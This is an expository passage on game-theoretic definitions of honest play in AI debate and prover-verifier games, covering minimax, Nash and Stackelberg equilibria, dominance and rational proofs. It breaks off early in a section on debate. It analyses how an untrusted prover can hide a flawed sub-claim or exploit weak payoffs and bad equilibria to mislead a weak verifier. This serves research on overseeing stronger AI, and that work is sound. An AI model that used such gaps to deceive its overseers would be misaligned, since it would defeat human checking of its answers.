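# Game-theoretic definitions of honest play in AI debate and prover-verifier games

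## Solution concepts, and four ways to say that honesty is optimal

AI debate and prover-verifier games are two methods for getting trustworthy answers from AI systems that are stronger than their supervisors. Each sets up a game whose rules and payoffs are meant to make honesty the best way to play. The idea comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Complexity theorists have long studied how a weak but trusted party can check the claims of a strong, untrusted one. Game theory has several definitions of "best", and a proof that honesty is best under one may not settle whether it is best under another.

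*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems with a human judge. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each system tries to maximise its probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The judge only has to settle the narrow point on which the debaters end up disagreeing, and need not be able to answer the question or follow a full argument for an answer. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

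A prover-verifier game usually has one strong player instead of two. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a game between two neural networks that learn together. The verifier is trusted but weak, and its payoff depends on answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover, which is strong but untrusted, sends the verifier a message and is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of a powerful system that writes programs in a way nobody can follow, and a weaker system that could not write them but has to decide whether each one meets its specification. The paper also generalises the game so that debate becomes a special case with two competing provers and one verifier.

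### Completeness and soundness

Both kinds of game inherit two requirements from the theory of interactive proofs. Take a set $X$ of possible inputs and the subset $S$ of inputs for which the claim is true. In Hammond and Adam-Day's statement, a prover $p$ and a verifier $v$ form a valid proof system when they satisfy:

- Completeness: if $x \in S$, then $v$ accepts with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ after talking with $p$.
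- Soundness: if $x \notin S$, then $v$ rejects with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$ after talking with any prover $p'$ whatever.

The two error probabilities must satisfy $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$. A verifier that ignores the prover and flips a coin has errors that sum to exactly 1, so the condition rules out only verifiers that do no better than that. Completeness requires just one prover that can convince the verifier of a true claim, but soundness must hold against every prover arguing for a false one. Soundness is weaker in a debate because the judge also hears from an opponent, so it requires only that an honest opponent can defeat a false claim.

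Completeness and soundness describe what happens when the players use given strategies, but not which strategies they will use when each pursues its own payoff. To determine that, we need a solution concept, a rule for selecting which of the players' available strategies count as the outcome of the game.

### A liar, a challenger and four sub-claims

One small game can illustrate most of the definitions. A claimant gives a wrong answer and supports it with four sub-claims that together imply it, so at least one must be false. The claimant makes exactly one false and chooses which. All four look equally plausible. A challenger picks one sub-claim, and the judge checks it. The judge can check any single sub-claim without error. If it is false, the challenger wins. Otherwise, the claimant wins.

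Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) treat this structure as the hard case for debate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. When an answer depends on all of $n$ sub-claims being true, a liar can hide a single mistake among them so that a check finds it with probability only $1/n$.

In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player does in every situation that might arise, including those that never do. The claimant in the small game has four strategies, one for each place to put the flaw, and the challenger has four, one for each sub-claim it might check. Game theorists call these pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. For instance, the challenger might roll a four-sided die to decide which sub-claim to check.

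The claimant's payoff is $u_1$ and the challenger's is $u_2$. A game is zero-sum if $u_1(s_1,s_2) + u_2(s_1,s_2) = 0$ for every pair of strategies $(s_1,s_2)$. From here on, payoffs are probabilities of winning, so they add up to 1 instead. Conitzer (2016) observes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a game with any constant sum is effectively equivalent to a zero-sum game. Here, subtracting one half from each payoff makes the sum zero.

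How often does the challenger catch the flaw? Suppose both players have to use pure strategies, with the flaw in sub-claim $i$ and the check on sub-claim $j$. The challenger's payoff $u_2(i,j)$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 if not, so

$$\max_j \min_i u_2(i,j) = 0, \qquad \min_i \max_j u_2(i,j) = 1.$$

The outcome of the game depends entirely on which player knows the other's choice. In the expression on the left, the challenger chooses a check and the liar, who knows the choice, puts the flaw somewhere else, so the challenger always loses. In the expression on the right, the liar places the flaw and the challenger, who can see it, checks that spot and always wins.

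Mixed strategies close the gap. A challenger that checks each sub-claim with probability 1/4 catches the flaw with probability 1/4 wherever it is. A liar that places the flaw in each sub-claim with probability 1/4 holds the challenger to 1/4 whatever it checks. Neither can do better than that. If the challenger checks some sub-claim less often, the liar can put the flaw there, and if the liar favours some sub-claim, the challenger can check that one. In symbols, with $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for mixed strategies,

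$$\max_{\sigma_2} \min_{i} u_2(i,\sigma_2) \;=\; \tfrac14 \;=\; \min_{\sigma_1} \max_{j} u_2(\sigma_1,j).$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest the other can hold it to, provided the players may mix their strategies freely. This payoff is the game's minimax value. Here it is 1/4 for the challenger and so 3/4 for the liar.

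### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

The minimax value concerns what each player can secure against the worst opponent. A Nash equilibrium concerns what the two players do together. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, defines it through best responses: a pair $(s_1^*, s_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone,

$$u_1(s_1^*,s_2^*) \ge u_1(s_1,s_2^*) \;\text{ for all } s_1, \qquad u_2(s_1^*,s_2^*) \ge u_2(s_1^*,s_2) \;\text{ for all } s_2.$$

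With pure strategies only, the four-sub-claim game has no Nash equilibrium. If the challenger checks the flawed sub-claim, the liar wants to move the flaw, and if the challenger checks a different one, the challenger wants to look elsewhere. (Matching Pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, also has no pure-strategy equilibrium.) With mixed strategies there is exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each sub-claim with equal probability. This agrees with a general result that Conitzer derives from von Neumann's theorem. In a zero-sum game, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if each player's strategy secures that player's side of the value. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) states one consequence, which is that equilibria in zero-sum games are interchangeable. If a game has two equilibria, player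 1's strategy from one and player 2's strategy from the other also form an equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium has no leader. In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player, the leader, fixes its strategy before the other player, the follower, chooses. Two conditions make the idea work. The leader cannot back out, and the follower sees what the leader has committed to. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a definition that, without its allowance for small errors, comes to this. Write $r(\ell)$ for the follower's reply once the leader has committed to $\ell$, and $\ell^*$ for the commitment the leader makes in equilibrium. Then, whatever other strategies $\ell$ and $f$ the leader and the follower might have used,

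$$u_F(\ell, r(\ell)) \ge u_F(\ell, f),$$
$$u_L(\ell^*, r(\ell^*)) \ge u_L(\ell, r(\ell)).$$

The follower always plays a best response, and the leader picks the strategy that does best given that response. When the follower has several equally good replies, the leader's outcome can depend on which one the follower picks. Hammond and Adam-Day have the leader assume that the follower will pick the one that is worst for the leader.

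The outcome depends on exactly what the follower sees. Suppose the liar leads in the small game and commits to the even mixture. The challenger learns only that each sub-claim contains the flaw with probability 1/4, so it catches the flaw a quarter of the time. If the liar instead picks a placement at random and then commits to it, the challenger sees the placement and always wins. Conitzer stresses this distinction between committing to a mixture and randomising over what to commit to.

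### Turn order and commitment order

The player who "goes first" in a debate may be first in turn order or first in commitment order. Turn order is the order of messages within a single debate or proof. Commitment order is the order in which the players fix their whole strategies. A trained model's strategy is its set of weights, so commitment order determines which network's weights are fixed while the other network adapts to them. When Anil and colleagues compare games in which the prover or the verifier plays first, they mean the order of choosing weights. Within each proof, the prover always sends its message before the verifier gives its verdict.

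Matching Pennies shows the difference between the order in which players move and the order in which they reveal their strategies. In the sequential version in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022), the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The first player still has two strategies, heads and tails, but the second now has four, because a strategy must specify a reply to each move. The second player wants the coins to differ, and can always win by playing tails after heads and heads after tails. This strategy works because the second player sees the first move, and it still wins if the second player announces it before the game.

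The four-sub-claim game behaves the same way if the challenger can see the flaw. The liar moves first, and the challenger has $4^4 = 256$ complete plans, since each plan needs a reply to each of four placements. The plan "check whichever sub-claim is flawed" catches every liar, whether or not the challenger announces it in advance. If the challenger instead has to name its check before the liar writes its argument, the liar has the 256 plans, and "put the flaw in a sub-claim the challenger did not name" always escapes. Changing the turn order therefore makes a different game, while changing the commitment order keeps the rules and changes only which player commits to a plan before the other chooses its best reply.

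In two large classes of zero-sum games, commitment order makes no difference to what a player can secure. Von Neumann's theorem covers one of these classes, finite games with mixed strategies. In the example, the challenger wins a quarter of the time whichever player commits first to its best mixture.

The other class consists of finite games with perfect information, in which players move in turn and see every earlier move, as in chess. Players don't need to randomise in these games, which can be solved by backward induction. This method starts at the last move of every possible line of play, marks the best option for the player making it, and replaces that position with the resulting payoff. It then repeats this one move earlier, until the opening position has a value. The marked moves form a complete plan for each player, and in a zero-sum game each plan guarantees its player at least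 the payoff that this value gives them, whatever the opponent does. If the only outcomes are wins and losses, one player therefore has a plan that always wins. Idealised debate is a game of this kind. Irving and colleagues write a two-step debate as $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$, meaning that on the question $q$ Alice can make a statement $x$ such that the judge $H$ sides with her whatever reply $y$ Bob gives. The quantifiers follow turn order and range over single messages. Whether Alice or Bob fixes a strategy first does not affect whether the formula is true.

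Both results can fail when the players' payoffs are not opposed, as in a prover-verifier game where the claim is true and the prover and verifier want the same verdict. Conitzer gives an example in which a player gets 1 if both players choose simultaneously, but can approach 2.5 if she can commit to a mixed strategy first. Commitment can also change the outcome in games of perfect information. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a good and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder could commit in advance to refusing anything under 99 percent, the proposer's best option would be to offer 99 percent.

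Both can also fail when some strategies are missing. If the liar and the challenger cannot randomise, the small game again comes out at 0 or 1, depending on who commits first. A player may also see every move but be unable to use that information. A challenger that reads all four sub-claims but cannot tell which is false has, in effect, the same four strategies as one that never read them. Irving and colleagues give this as a reason to speak of Nash equilibria rather than optimal play, since a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. For a similar reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have their debaters, whose computing power is limited, commit in a fixed order, with the prover first.

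### Adding an honest argument

So far the claimant could only lie. Now let it choose between the wrong answer with a hidden flaw and the correct answer with four true sub-claims. No check can hurt the honest argument, so it always wins. The claimant's winning probabilities are:

| Claimant's strategy | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw in 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
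| Flaw in 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw in 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flaw in 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To compare two rows one needs the notion of dominance. In Apt's definitions, a strategy $s$ strictly dominates $s'$ if it does better against every opponent strategy $c$,

$$u_1(s,c) > u_1(s',c) \;\text{ for all } c,$$

and weakly dominates it if it never does worse and sometimes does better,

$$u_1(s,c) \ge u_1(s',c) \;\text{ for all } c, \quad\text{with } > \text{ for at least one } c.$$

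A strategy is strictly (or weakly) dominant if it strictly (or weakly) dominates all the player's other strategies. Apt also defines a plain "dominates", which requires only the first half of the second line and so allows ties everywhere. *An Ordinal Minimax Theorem* (2014) calls this relation weak dominance, and other sources call it "very weak dominance".

Honesty is weakly dominant in the table because it ties with each lie in three columns and beats it in the fourth. It is not strictly dominant because of those ties.

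Honesty is also the only strategy that the claimant can play in a Nash equilibrium. The claimant can always switch to honesty and win, so in equilibrium its winning probability must already be 1. Suppose it lies with some positive probability, putting the flaw in sub-claim 2, for example. If the challenger ever checks sub-claim 2, the claimant wins with probability less than 1. If the challenger never checks it, the challenger can gain by starting to. Either way, one player would gain by switching strategies, so the pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

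An honest equilibrium can still give the claimant no reason to prefer honesty. The challenger loses to an honest claimant whatever it does, so every way of choosing a check is a best response. One such equilibrium pairs an honest claimant with a challenger that always checks only sub-claim 1. Against this challenger, the claimant would win just as surely with a flaw in sub-claim 2 as by telling the truth. Honesty is still an equilibrium strategy because the definition requires only that the claimant can't do better by switching.

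### Four claims about honesty

Results about debate and prover-verifier games tend to make one or more of four claims. Let $h$ be an honest strategy for player 1, and let $c$ range over the opponent's strategies.

- Existence: some equilibrium is honest.
- Uniqueness: every equilibrium is honest.
- Guarantee: honesty secures a stated payoff $v$ against any opponent, that is, $u_1(h,c) \ge v$ for all $c$.
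- Dominance: honesty is a best reply to every opponent, that is, $u_1(h,c) \ge u_1(s,c)$ for all $c$ and every alternative $s$.

Existence is the weakest of these and is not very useful alone, since players may settle into some other equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped for uniqueness, suggesting that both agents try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise count a protocol as a success if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. Dominance, as defined here, permits ties, so it matches Apt's definition of a dominant strategy rather than a strictly dominant one.

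A claim that an equilibrium exists or is unique is ambiguous until it specifies the kind of equilibrium. In the game in the table, every Nash equilibrium is honest, but the Stackelberg equilibria depend on which player leads. If the claimant leads, it has to be honest, because the challenger will check the sub-claim most likely to contain a flaw. If the challenger leads, the claimant can win against any commitment by being honest. Every commitment therefore gives the challenger a payoff of zero, and "always check sub-claim 1" is as good as any other. Putting a flaw in sub-claim 2 is then a best response, so there is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the claimant lies and wins. This is consistent with von Neumann's theorem, since the payoffs are the same whichever player leads. The payoffs don't measure honesty, because this challenger is rewarded for catching lies and not for the correctness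 of the final answer.

The honest row contains nothing but ones, and a good deal depends on that. Suppose the judge sometimes errs against true arguments, so that honesty wins with probability $w$ whatever the challenger checks, and leave the rest of the table as it was. With "equilibrium" meaning Nash equilibrium:

| $w$ | Some equilibrium honest | Every equilibrium honest | Payoff honesty secures | Honesty dominant |
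|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | 0.9 | no |
| 0.75 | yes | no | 0.75 | no |
| 0.7 | no | no | 0.7 | no |

The threshold is 3/4 because a liar can win that often by hiding the flaw at random. Below it, honesty still has a good guarantee, but no rational claimant is honest in equilibrium. At $w = 0.9$ honesty is again the only equilibrium strategy. It is no longer dominant, though, because against a challenger that always checks sub-claim 1, a flaw in sub-claim 2 wins every time and the truth wins only nine times in ten. The challenger's equilibrium behavior is better than when honesty wins for certain. In that case the challenger can be lazy in equilibrium, because a claimant gains nothing by exploiting it. At $w = 0.9$ a claimant would gain, so the challenger has to check every sub-claim at least a tenth of the time.

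Repeating the debate also magnifies the effect of any shortfall of $w$ below 1. One random check misses the flaw with probability 3/4, so the obvious remedy is to run the debate many times and reject the answer if the claimant loses even once. With 17 independent runs, a liar's chance of survival falls below 1 percent. An honest claimant with $w = 1$ survives all 17, but one with $w = 0.9$ and independent errors does so with a probability of only about 0.17.

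The step from the first row of the table to the second reflects a general rule. Let $M$ be the highest payoff that the game can give player 1. If honesty secures $M$, then for every opponent strategy $c$ and every alternative $s$,

$$u_1(h,c) = M \ge u_1(s,c),$$

so honesty is dominant. It is weakly dominant in the stricter sense too, as long as each alternative falls short of $M$ against at least one opponent. If honesty secures only $v < M$, the argument breaks, because some lie might earn more than $v$ against some opponent. What survives is a bound: a player that abandons honesty can never gain more than $M - v$. So a guarantee close to the maximum gives something close to dominance, and a low one gives very little.

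By checking each of the four sub-claims with equal probability, the challenger wins against a liar with probability at least 1/4, and no other strategy guarantees more. But if the liar happens to put the flaw in sub-claim 2 every time, always checking sub-claim 2 wins every time, while the even mixture still wins one time in four. The mixture is therefore minimax optimal but not a best reply to that liar. The same distinction matters for the protocol of Li and colleagues. There, an honest defender of a true claim, Alice, wins with probability 1, so dominance follows immediately. Her honest opponent, Bob, catches a false claim in a single run with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of rounds and $\rho$ measures how strongly each argument depends on small errors in its sub-claims (for four sub-claims that must all be true, $\rho = 4$). Because this guarantee is below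 1, dominance does not follow from it without further argument.

The order of quantifiers in a guarantee also matters. "One strategy beats all opponents" has the form $\exists h\, \forall c$, while "each opponent is beaten by some strategy" has the form $\forall c\, \exists h$, which lets the winning strategy depend on the opponent. For each of the four placements of the flaw, some check always wins if the placement is known, but no single check wins against all four, and the best single mixture of checks wins a quarter of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use both forms in one theorem. For completeness, one honest prover does well against every opponent, however large. For soundness, every prover strategy has an opponent that limits its payoff, and the construction of that opponent requires the prover's strategy to be fixed first. Li and colleagues call a condition of the second form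 technically much weaker.

It can still be strong enough for uniqueness. If honesty guarantees the highest payoff in a zero-sum game, and every lie loses at least sometimes to some available opponent, then every Nash equilibrium is honest, by the reasoning given above for sub-claim 2. Different lies can lose to different opponents, but each lie then has to face an opponent that beats it. For example, a challenger that has learned to check only sub-claim 2 beats the liar it practised against, but loses to the same liar if the flaw moves to sub-claim 3.

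## Honest provers in complexity theory before AI debate (1981 to 2019)

For decades before anyone proposed using AI systems as the players, complexity theorists studied games in which a weak referee judges powerful players. They disagreed about what makes the outcome trustworthy. Some proved that the player with the true claim can always win. Others assumed that one player is honest and asked what a referee could do given that assumption. A later group paid the players and tried to make the true answer the most profitable.

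### Two players arguing in public

*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) describes a machine with two kinds of branches. At an existential branch, the machine accepts if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance. At a universal branch, it accepts only if every next step does. The same rules describe a game in which one player chooses the next step at existential branches and tries to make the machine accept, while the other chooses at universal branches and tries to make it reject. The machine accepts exactly when the first player has a winning strategy.

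Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes the version with a referee. Two players with unlimited computing power see an input $x$. $P_1$ claims that $x \in S$, and $P_0$ denies it. They take turns writing messages that everyone can read, and the number and length of the messages are at most polynomial in the length of $x$. A polynomial-time referee then reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game decides $S$ if $P_1$ has a winning strategy whenever $x \in S$ and $P_0$ has one whenever $x \notin S$.

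Suppose, for example, that $P_1$ claims there is a true-or-false value for $a$ that equals $b$ whatever value $b$ takes. $P_1$ picks $a$, and $P_0$, who has seen the choice, picks $b$. The claim is false, and $P_0$ refutes it by picking the opposite of $a$. If the claim had been that some value of $a$ makes "$a$ or $b$" true for every $b$, then $P_1$ would win by setting $a$ to true. Chandra and colleagues proved that games of this kind decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, those that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. (The debate proposal of 2018 builds on this correspondence.)

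The player whose claim is true has a strategy that always wins, so honesty is dominant in this model, and the order in which the players commit to their strategies makes no difference. However, the players need enough computing power to find the winning strategy.

Feigenbaum reports that the link with PSPACE still holds if $P_0$ tosses coins instead of playing strategically. It also holds if the referee reads only a constant number of bits of the exchange, chosen with a little randomness, as long as the players encode their messages suitably. In this last version, $P_1$ still wins every time when it is right, so its honest strategy is dominant, but the definition guarantees $P_0$ only a 2/3 probability of winning when $P_0$ is right.

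### Private messages

In a refereed game, the referee instead talks to each player separately. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced this model, and Feige and Kilian worked out much of its power in 1997. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) describes one prover trying to convince the referee that $x \in S$ and the other that $x \notin S$, each through private messages.

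When all turns are public, either $P_0$ or $P_1$ can force a win, but when some moves are hidden, it may be that neither can, as in the four-sub-claim game. A definition based on who has a winning pure strategy then doesn't apply. Mixed strategies give every such game a value, and Feigenbaum calls them essential to the framework.

A refereed game decides $S$ with a margin for error when:

- for every $x \in S$, $P_1$ has a mixed strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 against every strategy of $P_0$;
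- for every $x \notin S$, $P_0$ has a mixed strategy that holds $P_1$ to at most 1/3 against every strategy of $P_1$.

The four-sub-claim game would not qualify because the best challenger catches a liar only a quarter of the time. A protocol designer must choose the referee's questions so that no input produces a game with a value between 1/3 and 2/3.

Of the four claims about honesty, the definition makes the third, a guarantee. If each prover wants only to win, the game is also zero-sum, so in every Nash equilibrium the referee reaches the right verdict with probability at least 2/3. This result does not show whether the winning prover's individual messages are true, and the strategies involved can be enormous. Feigenbaum notes that a pure strategy in these games has exponential size and that a mixed one could have doubly exponential size.

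How much the referee can decide depends on who sees what and for how long:

| Messages | Rounds | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|
| Public | polynomially many | PSPACE |
| Private | one | PSPACE |
| Private | polynomially many | EXP |
| Private, and $P_1$ forgets its own earlier messages | polynomially many | NEXP |

EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. NEXP contains those whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, and it includes all of EXP, which includes PSPACE. So one private round is as powerful as polynomially many public ones, and more private rounds add power unless PSPACE and EXP are equal. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Koller and Megiddo proved that such games never go beyond EXP, and apparently little is known about numbers of rounds between one and polynomially many. In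 the last row, the prover's worse memory helps the referee, because a prover that cannot remember its earlier answers cannot adjust later ones to fit them.

### Assuming that one server is honest

Kol and Raz mention in passing that refereed games assume the prover who is right is honest and follows the protocol. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum based a practical scheme on a version of this assumption in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer sends the same job to two or more servers and gets the right result as long as at least one of them is honest, even if the client does not know which one.

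If the servers return the same result, the client accepts it. If the results differ, the client looks for a step where the computations diverge. Each server commits to the state of its computation at every step using a hash tree, which ties a large body of data to one short string. Two servers that start from the same input and end with different outputs must agree just before some step and disagree just after it. The client finds such a step by binary search, which takes about 30 comparisons for a computation of a billion steps, and then runs that step itself to see which server was wrong. Canetti and his co-authors built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on live cloud servers.

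They also gave a one-round protocol for computations that parallelise well. Its security does not depend on limiting the cheating server's computing power. Kol and Raz, who found a similar result independently, generalised it to any number of rounds. To evaluate a circuit (a network of logic gates) of size $s$ and depth $d$ in $r$ rounds, the client and the servers exchange about $d^{1/r}$ bits, times a factor polylogarithmic in $s$. The honest server's work is only polynomial in $s$, so a real company could play that role. This is a large change from the older theory, whose players had unbounded computing power.

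None of this explains why a server would be honest. Kol and Raz's definition assumes that one prover follows the prescribed strategy, and requires the output to be correct with high probability whatever the other prover does. It includes no payoffs, so it defines no equilibrium. If both servers return the same wrong result, perhaps because both saved money by skipping the work, the client finds no disagreement and accepts the result. Assuming that one server is honest is reasonable when the servers belong to unrelated firms with reputations to lose, but much less so when they share a reason to cheat. *Refereed Learning* (2025) still makes this assumption. In it, a learner judges the quality of opaque models with the help of two competing provers, one of which is honest.

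### Paying one prover for the truth

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, dropped both the opponent and the honest party. Their single prover, Merlin, cares only about money. Arthur, the verifier, pays him according to a published reward rule $R$, and the protocol computes a function $f$ if the true answer earns strictly more on average than any other:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x, f(x))] > \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{for every } y \ne f(x).$$

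Merlin is the only player, so no equilibrium concept is needed. Arthur in effect commits first by publishing the rule, which leaves Merlin with an ordinary maximisation problem whose only solution is to tell the truth.

The tool that makes this possible is a proper scoring rule, a way of paying forecasters so that they do best by reporting the probability they believe. Take an outcome that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The forecaster reports $q$ before seeing it and receives $1-(\text{outcome}-q)^2$. The average payment is

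$$1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \;=\; 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when $q=p$. With $p = 0.7$, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.70.

Azar and Micali use such a rule to have Merlin count. Given a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables, Arthur wants to know how many of the $2^n$ assignments make it true, a problem believed to be far too hard to solve in polynomial time. Merlin sends only a number $y$. Arthur reads $y/2^n$ as a forecast that a random assignment will satisfy the formula, draws one assignment at random, checks it, and pays Merlin by the score. Their reward is exactly twice the quadratic score above. Merlin has to answer before the draw. If he saw the result first, he would forecast 0 or 1 to match it and collect the full payment.

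Arthur cannot verify the count, and one random assignment tells him almost nothing about it. He accepts any count the prover gives, but a false one pays the prover less on average. Soundness, by contrast, requires that a false claim fail the verifier's test with high probability, whatever the prover wants.

Rational proofs can decide many problems with few messages. With any constant number of rounds, they cover exactly the counting hierarchy, a family of problems built by nesting questions about whether more than half the members of a huge set have a given property. With polynomially many rounds, they cover PSPACE, as classical interactive proofs do.

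### How much a lie costs

A forecaster who reports 0.69 instead of 0.70 loses $(0.01)^2 = 0.0001$ in expectation, a ten-thousandth of the largest possible payment. Truth is still the unique maximiser, but the incentive to report it exactly is weak. The misreport does no harm if the client wants to know whether the probability is at least one half, but it reverses the answer if the client wants to know whether it is at least 0.7.

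The *utility gap* measures this. A protocol has a utility gap of $u$ if every wrong answer lowers the prover's expected payment by at least $1/u$, so a smaller gap gives a stronger incentive to answer correctly. In the forecasting example, reporting 0.69 instead of 0.7 flips the answer but lowers the expected payment by at most $1/10{,}000$, so the gap is at least 10,000.

If Merlin's count is off by one, his forecast moves by $1/2^n$ and his expected reward under Azar and Micali's scheme falls by $2/4^n$. With 100 variables, that is about $10^{-60}$. Suppose exactly half the assignments satisfy the formula and Arthur has asked whether at least half do. Merlin can then give Arthur the wrong answer by reporting one too few, and he loses only that amount. Arthur cannot fix this by paying more, because he would have to multiply the whole reward by something like $10^{60}$.

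The payments become even smaller when there are several rounds, because Merlin might lie in the first round if that could earn him more in the second. Azar and Micali prevent this by multiplying each successive payment by $\gamma = \Delta/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the least Merlin can lose by lying in one round. Everything he could gain later is then less than what he loses now. For the counting problem, with the score scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ can be as small as $4^{-n}$, which makes the second payment about $4^{-n}$ times the first. The proof is correct, but it assumes a prover that responds to differences in payment too small for any real prover to notice.

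### Several selfish provers

In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2019) propose a model in which the verifier pays each prover separately and each maximises its own payment, so the provers are neither a team nor strict opponents. They criticise refereed games because one side must win, which forces the designer to assume that at least one prover can be trusted to tell the truth. This criticism seems too strong for a refereed game with fixed sides and provers who want to win, because the right verdict then follows from the value of the game. It applies better to delegated computation, where companies selling computing time have no particular reason to contradict each other.

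Their conference slides give an example with dollar amounts. Bob has to say whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. If he says no, he gets \$1 and the game ends. If he says yes, he supplies a colouring, and Alice either accepts it (Bob gets \$2, Alice \$1) or names a link that she claims is bad, which the verifier checks. If the link is bad, Alice gets \$2 and Bob loses \$1. If it is fine, Bob gets \$2 and Alice loses \$1. By backward induction, Alice does best to report a bad colouring and accept a good one. Bob expects this, so he sends a valid colouring if there is one and otherwise says no.

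Nash equilibrium is enough in that example, but not in Chen and colleagues' protocol for NEXP. The first prover says whether $x \in S$. If it says no, both provers receive 1/2. If it says yes, the verifier questions them separately using a classical two-prover proof, and each receives 1 if their answers pass and −1 if they fail.

Suppose that $x \in S$, so the right answer is yes. The first prover says no, and the second plans to answer nonsense if questioned. The first cannot gain by switching to yes, because the verifier would then question the second, whose answers would make both provers lose. The second cannot gain by changing its plan, because the verifier never questions it. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the verifier gets the wrong answer. The equilibrium depends on the second prover's plan for a part of the game that play never reaches, and Nash equilibrium does not require such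 plans to be optimal.

Game theorists' standard remedy is sequential equilibrium, which requires every player to respond well at every point where it might have to move, even if play never reaches that point. A player who cannot see the other's messages may not know what has happened, so it needs beliefs about the history. Bayes' rule supplies these beliefs on the expected path of play, but off that path there is nothing to update from. Sequential equilibrium therefore adds an explicit system of beliefs that must meet a consistency condition, which Chen and colleagues find somewhat artificial.

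They use a stronger requirement, *strong sequential equilibrium*, in which a player's action at an unreached point must be a best response whatever the player believes about how play got there. Equivalently, the same action must be best against every history the player cannot rule out. Many games have no such equilibrium. This would be a serious defect for analysing existing games, but a protocol designer can choose the rules so that one exists.

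This rules out the bad equilibrium if the first prover would have answered the verifier's questions properly, because the second prover's best response is then to answer properly too, and its plan to answer nonsense fails the test. But if both provers plan to answer nonsense, neither can make the proof work by changing its own plan. Each plan is then a best response to the other, and the wrong answer remains possible even in a strong sequential equilibrium. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second filter, which discards an equilibrium if another pays every player at least as much and at least one player more. They apply it to each part of the game that can stand as a game of its own, working backwards from the end. Here the equilibrium with proper answers pays each prover 1 instead of 1/2, so the filter discards the bad equilibrium.

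They call what remains a dominant strong sequential equilibrium. "Dominant" here means that the equilibrium ranks above others by the payments it gives, not that a strategy is a best reply to every opponent. A protocol counts as a non-cooperative rational proof if at least one such equilibrium exists and all of them lead the verifier to the correct answer. The definition doesn't cover how a prover fares against an opponent who plays badly. It also assumes that the provers will find the better equilibrium, even when no single prover could gain by leaving the worse one.

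The utility gap carries over, requiring that some prover lose a noticeable amount in a part of the game that play actually reaches. In the NEXP protocol, the loss from lying stays large however long the input is. Each prover loses 1/2 by falsely saying no. If false claims pass the questioning at most a third of the time, falsely saying yes earns at most $-1/3$ on average, whereas the truth would have earned 1/2.

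Using that protocol as a component, Chen and colleagues show that non-cooperative provers with a polynomial utility gap can decide everything a polynomial-time computer could decide with access to an infallible solver of NEXP problems. One prover announces the answers to all the computer's questions in advance. The verifier runs the computation with those answers, picks one question at random, and has two other provers settle it. The first prover gets 1 if its answer matches theirs and 0 if not. With 100 questions and a single false answer, the verifier catches the lie only one time in a hundred, much as the challenger usually missed the flaw in the four-sub-claim game. But the liar expects 0.99 while an honest prover gets 1. This difference is enough to make honesty the better choice if the prover cares about a hundredth of its payment and the other two answer correctly whenever the verifier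 calls on them.

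## Debate as a zero-sum game (2018 to 2019)

Irving and colleagues adapted the public version of complexity theory's refereed games into a proposal for training AI systems. A person acts as the referee, and the question can be anything a person might ask. Both players choose what to argue, whereas the rules of the original games assign each player a side.

### The rules and the hopes

In their game, Alice and Bob each answer a question $q$ and then take turns arguing before a judge, who picks the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is used for training, and afterwards a user can take an agent's answer without running the debate.

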